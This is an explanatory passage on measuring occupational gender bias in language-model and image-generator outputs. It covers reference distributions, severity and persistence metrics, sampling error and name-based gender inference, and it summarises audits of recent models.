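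Image generators raise the same problem. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared the percentage of men in generated pictures with labour data for 75 professions. Relative to the data, models added more men in stereotypically male professions than in stereotypically female ones. The difference was 17.6 percentage points against US figures but 11.4 against global figures. US figures would be an odd choice for prompts in Persian. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used Iranian and global statistics for jobs such as nurse and psychologist.

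Official job categories are often broader than the words in a prompt. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had to compare a model's "scientists" with everyone in life, physical and social science occupations. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, had the same problem when they looked for UK figures on 422 roles. They found figures for 290 and judged more than a quarter of those questionable. "Manager", for example, appeared in 1,336 job descriptions across 121 official categories.

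Small numbers cause a less visible error. The UK source marked some groups as too small to estimate reliably, and Garnham and colleagues could not tell these groups from empty ones. From the smallest published figure, they inferred that such a group might contain up to 4,713 people. This hardly matters for electricians, because with 470,749 men the true share of women could be at most about 1%. But there were only 6,305 male shoemakers, so the share of women could be as high as 43% even though it appears as 0%. A model that wrote about female shoemakers might therefore seem to be correcting a stereotype when it was describing the workforce accurately.

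The figures also cover only two genders, so they provide no share of non-binary nurses to compare a model's stories with. In the United States this is unlikely to change soon. According to NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* (2025), the Census Bureau took steps to remove gender identity questions from at least four surveys after an executive order by President Trump. The Census Project's *LGBTQ Data at the Census Bureau* (2026) reports that the bureau also halted research on adding such questions to the American Community Survey, a large annual population survey.

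The US employment figures also exclude housework, volunteering, active-duty military service, and anyone living in a prison or similar institution. They leave out second jobs, so an office worker who cleans houses at weekends does not count as a cleaner. These omissions matter most for unpaid or informal work, where a model's portrayal of women may be least flattering, as it was when GPT-2 wrote about prostitutes.

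Even a perfectly accurate table of who holds each job would record the effects of past discrimination. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) calls this historical bias, and notes that it arises even if data are "perfectly measured and sampled". It gives the example that women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. The paper argues that the people affected should help judge whether an image search for "CEO" would do harm by returning that percentage, even if their decision goes against accurate data.

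That diagnosis depends on what one believes a fair labour market would look like. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), historical bias exists when something varies with group membership "but in principle it should not". Someone who thinks women and men would choose different jobs even under fair conditions can accept the 20% figure for kiln inspectors without calling it biased, while someone who thinks they would make the same choices will see the shortfall as a sign of injustice.

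### The text a model learned from

Comparing a model's outputs with its training text shows what the model inherited and what it changed. If women are 15% of the kiln inspectors in the training text and 35% of those in the model's stories, the developer cannot say that the model simply copied the text. But the comparison gives no reason to think that 15% was a good starting point. A model can greatly improve on lopsided text and still make nearly every inspector a man.

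The main obstacle to comparing outputs with training text is that most commercial developers do not publish that text. Gadhia and colleagues chose OLMo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the data. They asked the model for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating a gender, then compared the results with 2025 US employment figures and with about 2.1 million sample requests and responses from one stage of post-training.

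The share of women among the model's characters exceeded their share of the workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations. Yet the post-training text associated most of the 15 occupations with men, even though female words such as "she" were 7.7% more frequent in it than male ones. Whether an evaluator finds that this text leans female or male depends on whether they count gendered words or look at mentions of these jobs. A comparison with the training data is therefore incomplete until the evaluator names the stage of training and what they counted. Gadhia and colleagues call the workforce figures a reference point, not a target for models to match.

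### What people believe about the workforce

If we worry that stories will reinforce readers' stereotypes, the most relevant reference is what readers already believe. Such beliefs may also affect people's choices. In *Gender representation begets gender representation*, Lourenco, Novick and colleagues (2026) asked 96 Americans to estimate women's share of 60 occupations. Female participants expected to belong more in occupations they thought had more women. Men's sense of belonging did not depend on their estimates.

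People are rather good at this task as a group. The average estimates in that study had a correlation of 0.891 with the real shares, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. Individual guesses were much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.639 after the researchers allowed for gender and education. So even if the average estimate for kiln inspectors is 25% women, many readers could think the job is almost entirely male and be surprised by 35%.

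For the UK roles with reliable official figures, Garnham and colleagues found a similar correlation of 0.849. But average estimates ranged only from 15% to 84% women, while the official figures ranged from 0% to 100%. People may have avoided the ends of the scale because it had steps of ten points, or because they wanted to seem open-minded.

A model that seems to correct a stereotype may only be reproducing what people already believe. Suppose an occupation is 3% female and people estimate 15%. If a model makes 15% of the workers women, its output is less skewed than the real workforce, but it also matches the popular estimate exactly. GPT-2 likewise tends to raise women's share in heavily male jobs, and Kirk and colleagues had no human estimates with which to rule out that it was reproducing popular belief.

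*What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?*, a follow-up to the UK study, points out that beliefs which match reality "are not necessarily benign". A reader who correctly believes that few kiln inspectors are women may treat a female applicant unfairly because of that belief.

Bas (2024), in *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, compared five OpenAI models with human ratings, US labour statistics and equal shares. The models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, read sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" and had to answer "male" or "female". Bas took the probabilities of the two answers and measured their distance from each reference by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

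*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*))

Here *P* is the model's distribution, *Q* is the reference, and the sum runs over the two genders. The result is zero when the distributions are identical. All five models were closest to the labour statistics, further from the human ratings and a long way from equal shares. The distance to equal shares was between 90% and 320% greater than the distance to the statistics. (The percentages for individual models are hard to reconcile with the paper's ranking of them, so the direction is safer than the sizes.)

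Bas's results don't show that the models had learned the workforce's proportions, because a confident one-word answer will always be closest to whichever reference leans furthest in the same direction. For example, if a model is certain that every kiln inspector is male, its divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.22 from the workforce, 0.29 from people's estimates and 0.69 from equal shares. The three references fall in the same order as in Bas's results, even though this model gives women no share of the job. The human ratings are also from 2003, so they may not reflect what people believe now.

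### One model, four verdicts

Testers who use the same reference distribution can still reach different verdicts, because how they ask the question can change the output more than which model they test. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Döll, Döhring and Müller (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 45 occupations. They used four tests, in which the model filled in a missing pronoun, chose the likelier of two sentences that differed only in the pronoun, continued an unfinished sentence, or listed ten first names for someone in the job.

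The researchers fitted a straight line to each set of results, with women's share of the workforce on one axis and their share of the outputs on the other. A slope of 1 means that a ten-point difference between two real occupations remains a ten-point difference in the outputs, and a lower slope means that the difference shrinks. The line's intercept is the predicted output for an occupation with no women. Applied to kiln inspectors, at 20% female, GPT-4o's lines predict very different results:

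| Test of GPT-4o | Slope | Intercept | Predicted share of women | Compared with the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing pronoun | 0.962 | −0.101 | 9% | Wider skew |
| Unfinished sentence | 0.754 | 0.027 | 18% | Close match |
| First names | 0.351 | 0.192 | 26% | Narrowed skew |
| Choice of two sentences | 0.329 | 0.686 | 75% | Overshoot |

These predictions are rough because, as Döll and colleagues acknowledge, a curve would fit some of the results better. Even so, a critic and a defender of GPT-4o could each have found a test that supported their view.

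The study also measured each model's average error against the workforce and against equal shares, and treated either as fair, depending on the context. Names came closest to equal shares for all four models, and also came closest to the workforce for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. This is possible because outputs that lie between two references need not be far from either.

Part of the advantage probably came from the format. A model that gives only its most likely pronoun tends to produce results near 0% or 100%, whereas a list of ten names can include both women and men. Döll and colleagues also counted each unisex name as half male and half female, which pulls the totals towards 50%. Two-thirds of GPT-4o's names for designers were unisex, so the result for that job had to fall between 33% and 67%. All four models are old, but tests of newer ones should also be checked for effects of the format.

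### How a narrowed skew can fail two tests at once

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) treats a departure from real-world proportions as a bias in its own right. It calls this *deviation bias* and distinguishes it from *stereotype bias*, in which a model consistently links a trait with a group. The paper tests for stereotype bias by comparing the outputs for different groups with one another, and for deviation bias by comparing the outputs for each group with population figures.

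A model's output can deviate from the real population with almost no stereotype bias. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini a person's name and asked for a profile, it made 99.8% of the men and 100% of the women politically liberal. The results for women and men were almost identical, but both were far from the American population. A model that exactly reproduced real differences between women and men would show stereotype bias but no deviation.

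Wang and colleagues did not measure deviation bias for occupations, because they considered the real distributions "difficult to obtain". They did find occupational stereotypes. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the job of engineer to 95.2% of people with male names and 22.2% of those with female names.

Applying their definitions to the kiln inspectors shows the difficulty with a model that narrows a skew. If 20% of the inspectors in its stories were women, the model would match the workforce but still link the job with men. At 50%, it would treat the genders alike but differ from the workforce by 30 percentage points. At 35%, it has both faults to a lesser degree. A sample of 100 stories would be enough to establish both. If the model's true rate were 20%, fewer than one in a thousand such samples would have 35 or more women, and if it were 50%, about two in a thousand would have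 35 or fewer.

The published deviation score would also reflect little of how close the model comes to the population. It is the proportion of comparisons that differ from the population by a statistically significant amount, so a small gap counts as much as a large one once the sample is big enough to detect it. Wang and colleagues report the size of each gap separately. They also describe their measure of deviation as purely descriptive and accept that reproducing real proportions may be undesirable where those proportions reflect social inequities.

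## Measuring how far a skew has shrunk and whether its pattern survives

A language model can halve the gap between women and men in every occupation and still leave the occupations in the same order, from most male to most female. An evaluator therefore needs one measure of severity (how large the skew is) and another of persistence (whether its pattern has survived). Both measures use many short texts about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify.

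### From prompts to percentages

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write prompts that name an occupation but give no hint of the worker's gender.
2. Run each prompt many times, starting a new conversation each time.
3. Read the main character's gender from a name, a pronoun or an explicit label.
4. Calculate women's share of the characters in each occupation.
5. Compare those shares with the chosen reference distribution.

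Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, followed this procedure with ten models and 106 occupations. They asked for the opening of a story about a plumber, for example, and for the main character's full name, so that they could classify the character's gender without mentioning gender in the prompt. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation, all in separate conversations.

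Sampling in separate conversations matters because a model that can see its earlier answers tends to balance them. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit. It answered 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations, but when they repeated the question within one conversation, each digit came up about 10% of the time. Across random-choice questions, the most frequent answer made up 77% of responses in separate conversations and 29% within one. An evaluator who requests 50 stories about nurses in a single conversation might therefore get an even mix of men and women, even if the stories users request one at a time are skewed.

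When prompts name the occupation, the evaluator decides how many stories each job gets, and so cannot use them to test whether the model, like GPT-2, would concentrate women in a few jobs if it picked the occupations itself.

### Three invented models

Suppose a workforce has five occupations of equal size, and three models write about them. The table gives women's share of each job.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 |
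|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Model A | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 25% | 56% | 75% | 88% | 96% |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Model A moves every job halfway to an even split. Model B triples the odds of a woman (women's share divided by men's) in every job. Model C gives every job except the third to one gender.

Models A and C could be the same program run at different temperatures. Temperature, which developers and users can set, controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely option. If a single choice between "he" and "she" settles a character's gender, a model that gives "she" a 40% chance will write only men at temperature zero. Model A would then produce Model C's results in the four uneven jobs. Vo and colleagues also found biased answers most often at temperature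 zero, so a result means little unless the temperature is reported with it.

### How large the skew is

The simplest measure of severity is the mean distance from equal shares. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is women's share of the model's characters in occupation *i*, and there are *k* occupations, it is

(1/*k*) Σ |*p*<sub>i</sub> − 0.5|

The workforce's distances are 40, 20, 0, 20 and 40 percentage points, which average 24. Model A's average is 12, Model B's is about 28 and Model C's is 40.

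For other references, or for more than two groups, the total variation distance does the same job. It compares the model's distribution *P* with a reference *Q* by adding up the differences for every group *g* and halving the total:

½ Σ |*P*(*g*) − *Q*(*g*)|

The result is the smallest proportion of characters who would have to change group for the two distributions to match. Suppose a job's workers are 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 12% Black and 8% Asian, and a model produces characters who are 20% White and 60% Hispanic, with the other shares unchanged. The differences are 40, 40, 0 and 0 points, and the distance is half their sum, or 40 points. The formula needs groups that do not overlap, so an evaluator cannot use the race and ethnicity columns of the US employment table without adjusting them.

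When the only categories are women and men, the total variation distance is the gap between the model's share of women and the workforce's. Averaged over the five jobs, this gap is 12 percentage points for Model A, 18 for Model B and 16 for Model C. By this measure, the model that removed women from two jobs is closer to the workforce than the one that added women in all five.

### Level shift and slope

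Distances do not show whether a model has raised women's share across the board or changed the differences between jobs. A regression can separate the two, but percentages are awkward for this, because adding 20 points to a job that is already 90% female would give 110%. Log-odds avoid the problem:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

They are zero for an even split, positive for a mostly female job and negative for a mostly male one. With *q*<sub>i</sub> as women's share in the reference, the evaluator fits the line

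logit(*p*<sub>i</sub>) = *a* + *b* × logit(*q*<sub>i</sub>)

The intercept *a* is the level shift and *b* is the slope, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the differences between occupations shrink.

For Model A, the workforce's log-odds are −2.20, −0.85, 0, 0.85 and 2.20, and the model's are −0.85, −0.41, 0, 0.41 and 0.85. Both sets average zero, so the level shift is zero. The slope is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the squared workforce values, which gives 4.41 / 11.09, or about 0.40. For Model B, the slope is exactly 1 and the level shift is ln 3, about 1.10. A slope of 1 means that Model B has not narrowed the differences between occupations. Looking only at the two male-dominated jobs could suggest otherwise, because women's share rises from 10% to 25% in one and from 30% to 56% in the other.

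Model C has no usable slope, because 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. A common fix is to add half a character to each gender's count, but the slope then depends on the sample size. It would be about 2.9 with 100 stories per job and about 4.2 with 1,000. It is better to report that the model gives some jobs entirely to one gender, and to rely on the distance instead.

Temperature also affects the slope. In the simple case where one word determines the gender, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so Model A's slope would rise from 0.40 to 0.80 without any change to the model.

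Slopes from different studies are often not comparable because they are calculated on different scales. A line fitted to Model B's plain percentages has a slope of 0.87, which looks like a slight narrowing. The slopes for GPT-4o's four tests also came from percentages, so they should not be compared with log-odds slopes. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 41 occupations, expresses the model's shares in log-odds but the workforce's as plain proportions. It measures the level shift at each group's median share of an occupation.

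Sociologists were separating overall levels from patterns before language models existed. Charles and Grusky, in *Models for Describing the Underlying Structure of Sex Segregation*, start from a model in which all countries share one pattern of segregation, compressed or expanded to different degrees. They wanted "margin-free" measures, which do not change merely because women make up more of the workforce. Odds ratios have this property. In the invented workforce, the odds that a worker is a woman are 81 times as high in job 5 as in job 1. Model B keeps this ratio at 81, while Model A cuts it to about 5.4.

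The most popular measure of segregation, the index of dissimilarity, lacks this property. It is the total variation distance between the distributions of women and men across jobs. It is 0.48 for the invented workforce and 0.50 for Model B, even though the ratios between jobs are unchanged. Grusky and Charles argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Sex Segregation Methodology* that researchers should stop trying to correct such indices for women's overall share.

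### Whether the order survives

Kendall's tau, which Kirk and colleagues used to compare GPT-2's order of occupations with the real one, has a simple formula. If *C* pairs of occupations agree and *D* pairs are reversed,

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

Five occupations make ten pairs. Models A and B keep all ten in order and score 1. Model C keeps eight in order and ties the other two, which gives 0.8, or 0.89 with the usual correction for ties.

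Tau does not measure the size of the skews. A model whose shares were 49%, 49.5%, 50%, 50.5% and 51% would also score 1, though few people would object to skews that small. Tau can also stay the same when a skew changes direction. Model B overshoots on job 2, turning it from mostly male to mostly female, without changing the order. An evaluator who wants to know whether skews have kept their direction should also count the occupations that cross 50%.

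### How concentrated each job is

The share of the most common group shows how close a model comes to giving every character in a job the same identity. With two groups, it adds no information beyond the distance from an even split, because it always equals 50% plus that distance. It becomes useful with several ethnic groups, where equal shares may be a poor baseline.

Shannon entropy takes all the groups into account:

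*H* = −Σ *P*(*g*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*g*)

Entropy is 0 when one group has every character, 1 when two groups have half each and 2 when four groups have a quarter each. Neither entropy nor the top share shows *which* group is the most common. In the example where the model swapped the White and Hispanic shares, the top share would stay at 60% and the entropy would not change, although 40% of the characters would be in the wrong group.

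| Measure | Workforce | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's average share | 50% | 50% | 68% | 50% |
| Mean distance from equal shares | 24 points | 12 points | 28 points | 40 points |
| Mean distance from the workforce | 0 | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| Level shift | 0 | 0 | 1.10 | Not finite |
| Slope | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | Not finite |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
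| Mean share of the commonest gender | 74% | 62% | 78% | 90% |
| Mean entropy | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Model C would look perfect on women's average share alone. Models A and B would have the same tau, although A halves the severity of the skew and B increases it. Severity and persistence therefore need separate numbers, as does the level shift if a model might have moved women's share of every job in the same direction. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* reports tau and the average signed difference from the reference, in which surpluses and shortfalls cancel out. That average detects a level shift like Model B's, but it would be zero for both A and C.

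### "Stereotype and Skew"

*Stereotype and Skew*, by de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), was an early paper to make this separation for language models. Its terms differ from the ones used here. In the paper, "skew" means a model's general preference for one gender, which is closer to a level shift, and "stereotype" means its tendency to match genders to the expected jobs. The researchers pointed out that a model that called everyone "he" would not be sorting jobs by gender, but would still treat the whole workforce as male.

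They used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which two workers appear and a pronoun refers to one of them. Half the sentences are pro-stereotypical, with a pronoun that fits the gender balance of the job in US statistics, and half are anti-stereotypical. The researchers hid the pronoun, took whichever of "he" and "she" the model found likelier, and calculated an F1 score for each gender. This score, out of 100, combines how often the model's "he" answers are right with how many of the true "he" cases it finds, and likewise for "she". With *M* and *F* for the male and female scores, the two measures are

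stereotype = ½(|*M*<sub>pro</sub> − *M*<sub>anti</sub>| + |*F*<sub>pro</sub> − *F*<sub>anti</sub>|)

skew = ½(|*M*<sub>pro</sub> − *F*<sub>pro</sub>| + |*M*<sub>anti</sub> − *F*<sub>anti</sub>|)

DistilBERT, a small model, scored 1.3 for stereotype and 61.2 for skew, because it predicted "he" almost everywhere. RoBERTa scored 32.8 for stereotype and 9.2 for skew. DistilBERT would have appeared nearly free of bias if only stereotype had been measured.

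Among the models they tested without further training, de Vassimon Manela and colleagues saw signs of a trade-off, in which models with less of one fault tended to have more of the other. This may partly be a result of the arithmetic, since a model that answers "he" for nearly every job has little room to vary its answers between jobs. The researchers left out sentences where the probabilities of the two pronouns were less than 0.1 apart, but in the rest the test counts only which pronoun was likelier, not by how much. The formulas also discard direction, so they do not show that RoBERTa's general preference was for women and DistilBERT's for men. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) adapted the distinction between the two faults to embeddings, the lists of numbers with which programs represent words.

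### How many outputs are enough?

If a model's true share of women in a job is *p*, then about 95% of samples of *n* independent outputs will land within this margin of it:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

When the share of women is near 50%, 100 outputs give a margin of error of 9.8 points either way. The 75 stories per job in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* give 11.3. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 outputs per job, or 12,000 for the five invented occupations. The margin is smaller for extreme shares. At 10% women, 100 outputs give about 6 points.

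Small samples also exaggerate severity in a model that is close to equality. Chance moves some jobs above 50% and others below, and the mean distance counts both as skew. A perfectly even model would appear to be about 4 points from equality with 100 outputs per job, and 0.8 points with 2,400. Small samples can also put jobs in the wrong order. In Model A, jobs 2 and 3 are ten points apart, and samples of 100 would reverse them about 7% of the time. A lower tau after a skew has narrowed may therefore mean only that the remaining gaps are too small for the sample to rank the jobs reliably.

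Researchers can avoid sampling by reading the probabilities the model assigns to each pronoun. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, C R and colleagues, 2022) does this with a benchmark called OccuGender. The method requires access to those probabilities and measures one point in a sentence, not a whole story.

### Errors from the wording of the prompt

A larger sample makes the estimate for one prompt more precise, but another prompt might give a different estimate. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, by Gao and Kreiss (2025), compared versions of the same prompts for six open models. Some versions mentioned gender, some gave an explicit instruction, and some did neither. The change in the split between "he", "she" and "they", measured by total variation distance, averaged about 0.5 for most models on a scale from 0 to 1.

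Prompts that looked more like a bias test consistently produced more "they" and less "he", so a test can make a model seem more neutral than it is in ordinary use. When Gao and Kreiss reworded two published benchmarks to make gender more prominent, some of the original biases reversed. Measures that counted the model's chosen answers tended to show larger changes than measures based on probabilities. Gao and Kreiss's prompts described people by features such as long hair or a moustache, so the effect may be larger or smaller for occupations.

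Choosing between words that seem interchangeable can also affect the results. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that for "a human being", the image generator GPT Image 1.5 produced almost only men, while Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced mostly women. Researchers therefore can't assume that any single neutral wording will work for every model.

The best protection against wording effects is to test every occupation with the same large set of prompts. OccuGender combines 50 prompt templates with each of its 40 jobs. If nurses appeared only in sentences about caring and engineers only in sentences about building, an evaluator could not separate the effect of the job from the effect of the wording. Evaluators should also publish the result for each wording next to the average, because an average of 35% women is much firmer evidence when the results range from 30% to 40% across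 prompts than when they range from 5% to 80%.

### Errors in reading gender

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* identified a character's gender from names rather than pronouns, because a first-person story may contain only "I", and in a story with several characters "she" may refer to someone else. The software's labels matched human labels for 98.77% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

Less accurate classification can create the appearance of a narrowed skew. Suppose software misreads a fraction *e* of women as men and the same fraction of men as women. Women's measured share is then

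*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

and every job's distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. If a model reproduced the invented workforce exactly and the software made 10% errors, the measured shares would be 18%, 34%, 50%, 66% and 82%. The mean distance would fall from 24 points to 19.2 and the slope from 1 to 0.70, although the model had corrected nothing. At the error rate in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, about 1.2%, the distance would shrink by only 2.5%.

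Real errors are rarely so symmetrical. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three commercial tools on 11,999 marathon runners who had reported their own gender. Without information about nationality, Gender API misread 12.1% of the women as men but only 4.7% of the men as women. Half the runners were women, but the tool applied that label to only 46.3% of those it classified, which an evaluator could mistake for a level shift towards men. The best tool, NamSor, made errors for 12.8% of runners from Asia and 0.4% of those from Europe. If a model gave its software engineers Chinese names and its carpenters English ones, the inferred genders would be far less reliable for the engineers.

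Evaluators can discard names that the software classifies with low confidence, which reduces errors but leaves some names unclassified. When Sebo and colleagues kept only NamSor's predictions with at least 90% confidence, errors among the classified names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but the combined share of misclassified and unclassified names rose to 21.7%. If the discarded names belong mostly to one gender or one kind of job, the gender shares calculated from the remaining names will be wrong even if every label is right.

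Ethnicity is harder to read from a name. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compared tools on North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters, and 89.3% of those labels were correct. Taken at face value, every tool's labels understated the difference in Democratic registration between White and Black voters, by 36% to 65%. Missing labels can also exaggerate a difference. Haiku disproportionately failed to label older Black voters, and its labels overstated the 4.3-year age difference between White and Black voters by six years.

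Fictional names cause further problems because models reuse a few names and invent others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) examined stories by 20 models. Only 52% of the named characters in English had a first name that appears in US Social Security records, and a model's most common name typically accounted for more than a fifth of its characters. If the software misreads that name, it puts all those characters in the wrong group. Checking the names a model uses most is therefore more useful than a high accuracy score on real people's names. Llama 3.3 70B gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories, too few to reliably estimate the share of its characters in each group from names alone.

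Some characters' gender is never stated. Gao and Kreiss checked texts that used "they" for one person and found a gender specified later in only 1.5% of them, so "they" needs its own category. Characters described as non-binary also need their own category, because software that infers gender from names misses them. Pipal and colleagues cite a survey of scholars in which every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

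The result can depend on how an evaluator counts characters whose gender is unknown. If 100 stories contain 40 men, 20 women and 40 characters of unknown gender, women are 33% of the characters with a known gender but 20% of all characters. If the unknown characters are men or women whom the software could not classify, women's true share could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so the evaluator cannot tell whether the job leans male or female.

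## What audits of recent models find

When recent language models write stories or profiles in English, they often portray mostly male professional jobs, such as software developer, as mostly female. They also make many manual jobs more male, and many care and office jobs more female, than they are in reality. GPT-2 moved male-dominated jobs a little closer to equality, which recent models seldom do. The patterns differ for ethnic groups, other languages and pictures, so a study's findings depend on which models it tested and what it asked them to do.

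### From pronoun puzzles to stories

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, found exaggerated stereotypes in an early test of chat models. They gave four unnamed models from that year ambiguous sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late. On average, the models were 6.8 times more likely to pick the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to pick the stereotypically male job when it was "he".

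These choices followed people's ratings of how male or female each job seems more closely than US labour statistics. For "he", Kendall's tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the statistics. For "she", the two were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.46. With "she", the models also chose female jobs more often, and male jobs less often, than either reference would predict. The format required a single choice, which probably caused some of that exaggeration. The models gave the same answer in all three repetitions of a question 90% of the time.

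A year later, Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav found a different pattern in stories. For *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o for "an inspiring story" about people in 20 professions, 100 times each. Women are about 20% of real software engineers, but they were 99% of those in Gemini's stories and all of those in Claude's. They are 31% of real chief executives, but were 94% of those in Gemini's stories and all of those in Claude's.

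The same models exaggerated other skews. More than a quarter of real butchers and farmers are women, but Claude's were all men. Its nurses, receptionists and cashiers were all women. The word "inspiring" may have encouraged stories about women succeeding in male professions, but it cannot easily explain why software engineers became female in the stories while farmers stayed male.

### More women in a familiar order

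Chen and colleagues repeated the story test on a larger scale in 2025, without asking for inspiration. They had ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta each write 7,950 stories at default settings. The stories covered the 106 occupations for which the researchers had both 2023 labour statistics and stereotype ratings published in 2003.

Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. The median occupation was more than 80% female in every model, compared with 52.7% in the US workforce. This means that more than half of the occupations were over 80% female in each model, so the count of 35 probably includes only the occupations where the models agreed.

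| Model | Women's average share, relative to the workforce | Tau with stereotype ratings | Tau with labour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +20.0 points | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +14.0 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +28.4 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +17.2 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | +21.8 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | +19.0 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +22.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
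| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | +29.2 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +17.5 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +19.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

All ten models raised women's average share above that in the workforce, and all ten ranked the jobs in an order closer to people's ratings than to the labour statistics. For GPT-4o mini, the two values of tau mean that, ignoring ties, about 84% of pairs of jobs were in the same order as in the ratings and about 80% in the same order as in the labour statistics. The models' average share of women, however, was further from the ratings than from the workforce, because people rated the jobs as more male than they are, by 5.4 points on average, while the models made them more female.

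The closer match with stereotypes is consistent but modest. For GPT-4o the two values differ by only 0.03, and the paper reports no test of the difference. The labour statistics also use broad job categories, with "writer" and "author" sharing one entry, which adds noise to the comparison with the workforce and would lower tau even if a model knew the true share for each job.

The average shift does not show how many jobs moved closer to equality and how many went past it. Chen and colleagues note that neutral or slightly male jobs, such as lawyer, often went past equality and became mostly female. Five jobs stayed at least 80% male, so the shift did not reach every job.

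### One gender per job

In an audit presented in June 2026, van der Linden and colleagues asked language models for personas, or invented profiles of individuals. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, from two American companies, DeepSeek V3.1, from a Chinese company, and Mistral-medium, from a French one. The prompt was "Generate a profile for:" followed by a job title and "in the United States". Each answer had to include a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a short biography.

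The researchers collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 from DeepSeek, each in a separate conversation. For 41 occupations that comes to about 1.27 million, although the paper gives a total of more than 1.5 million. They compared the results with US labour statistics for 2023.

To describe the results, the paper sets out five patterns. Each is a shape on a chart with a group's real share of a job along the bottom and its share in the model's output up the side:

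- **Reality:** the jobs lie on the diagonal, because the output matches the workforce.
- **Stereotype exaggeration:** the line is steeper than the diagonal, so male jobs become more male and female jobs more female.
- **Stereotype reduction:** the line is flatter, so skewed jobs look more balanced.
- **Overrepresentation:** the group's share is too high whatever the job.
- **Underrepresentation:** its share is too low whatever the job.

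The patterns can occur together. A model might raise the share of women in every job and also widen the differences between jobs, which would combine a level shift with a slope above 1.

A narrowed skew is a case of stereotype reduction, which the paper does not treat as a success in itself. It warns that more balanced numbers can be "surface fairness" that hides deeper disparities, such as in how a model describes the people it invents. It is equally cautious about the reality pattern, where a model's output matches the workforce, because this can make existing inequalities look natural.

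Three of the four models rarely mixed genders within a job. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same one. Gemini's figure was 89%, but it still made 20 of the 41 occupations more than 90% male or female. If a designer asked one of these models for 50 truck drivers, the profiles would show which gender the model usually assigns to the job but almost nothing about the gender split in the real workforce.

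The models usually favored the gender that holds the majority in the real workforce. They reversed that majority in 27 of 164 combinations of model and occupation (16%, across four models and 41 occupations). Twenty of those reversals put women in the majority in male-dominated jobs. All four models did this for chefs, who are 23% women in the workforce but were between 59% and 100% women in the profiles.

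Gemini 2.5 produced ten of the reversals. It made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce, and 78% of engineers, compared with 15%. Van der Linden and colleagues think efforts to diversify the model's output probably overcorrected. In the other 137 combinations, the majority gender was the same as in the workforce, and its share was usually larger. Men outnumbered women by the most among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

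### A total that conflicts with its parts

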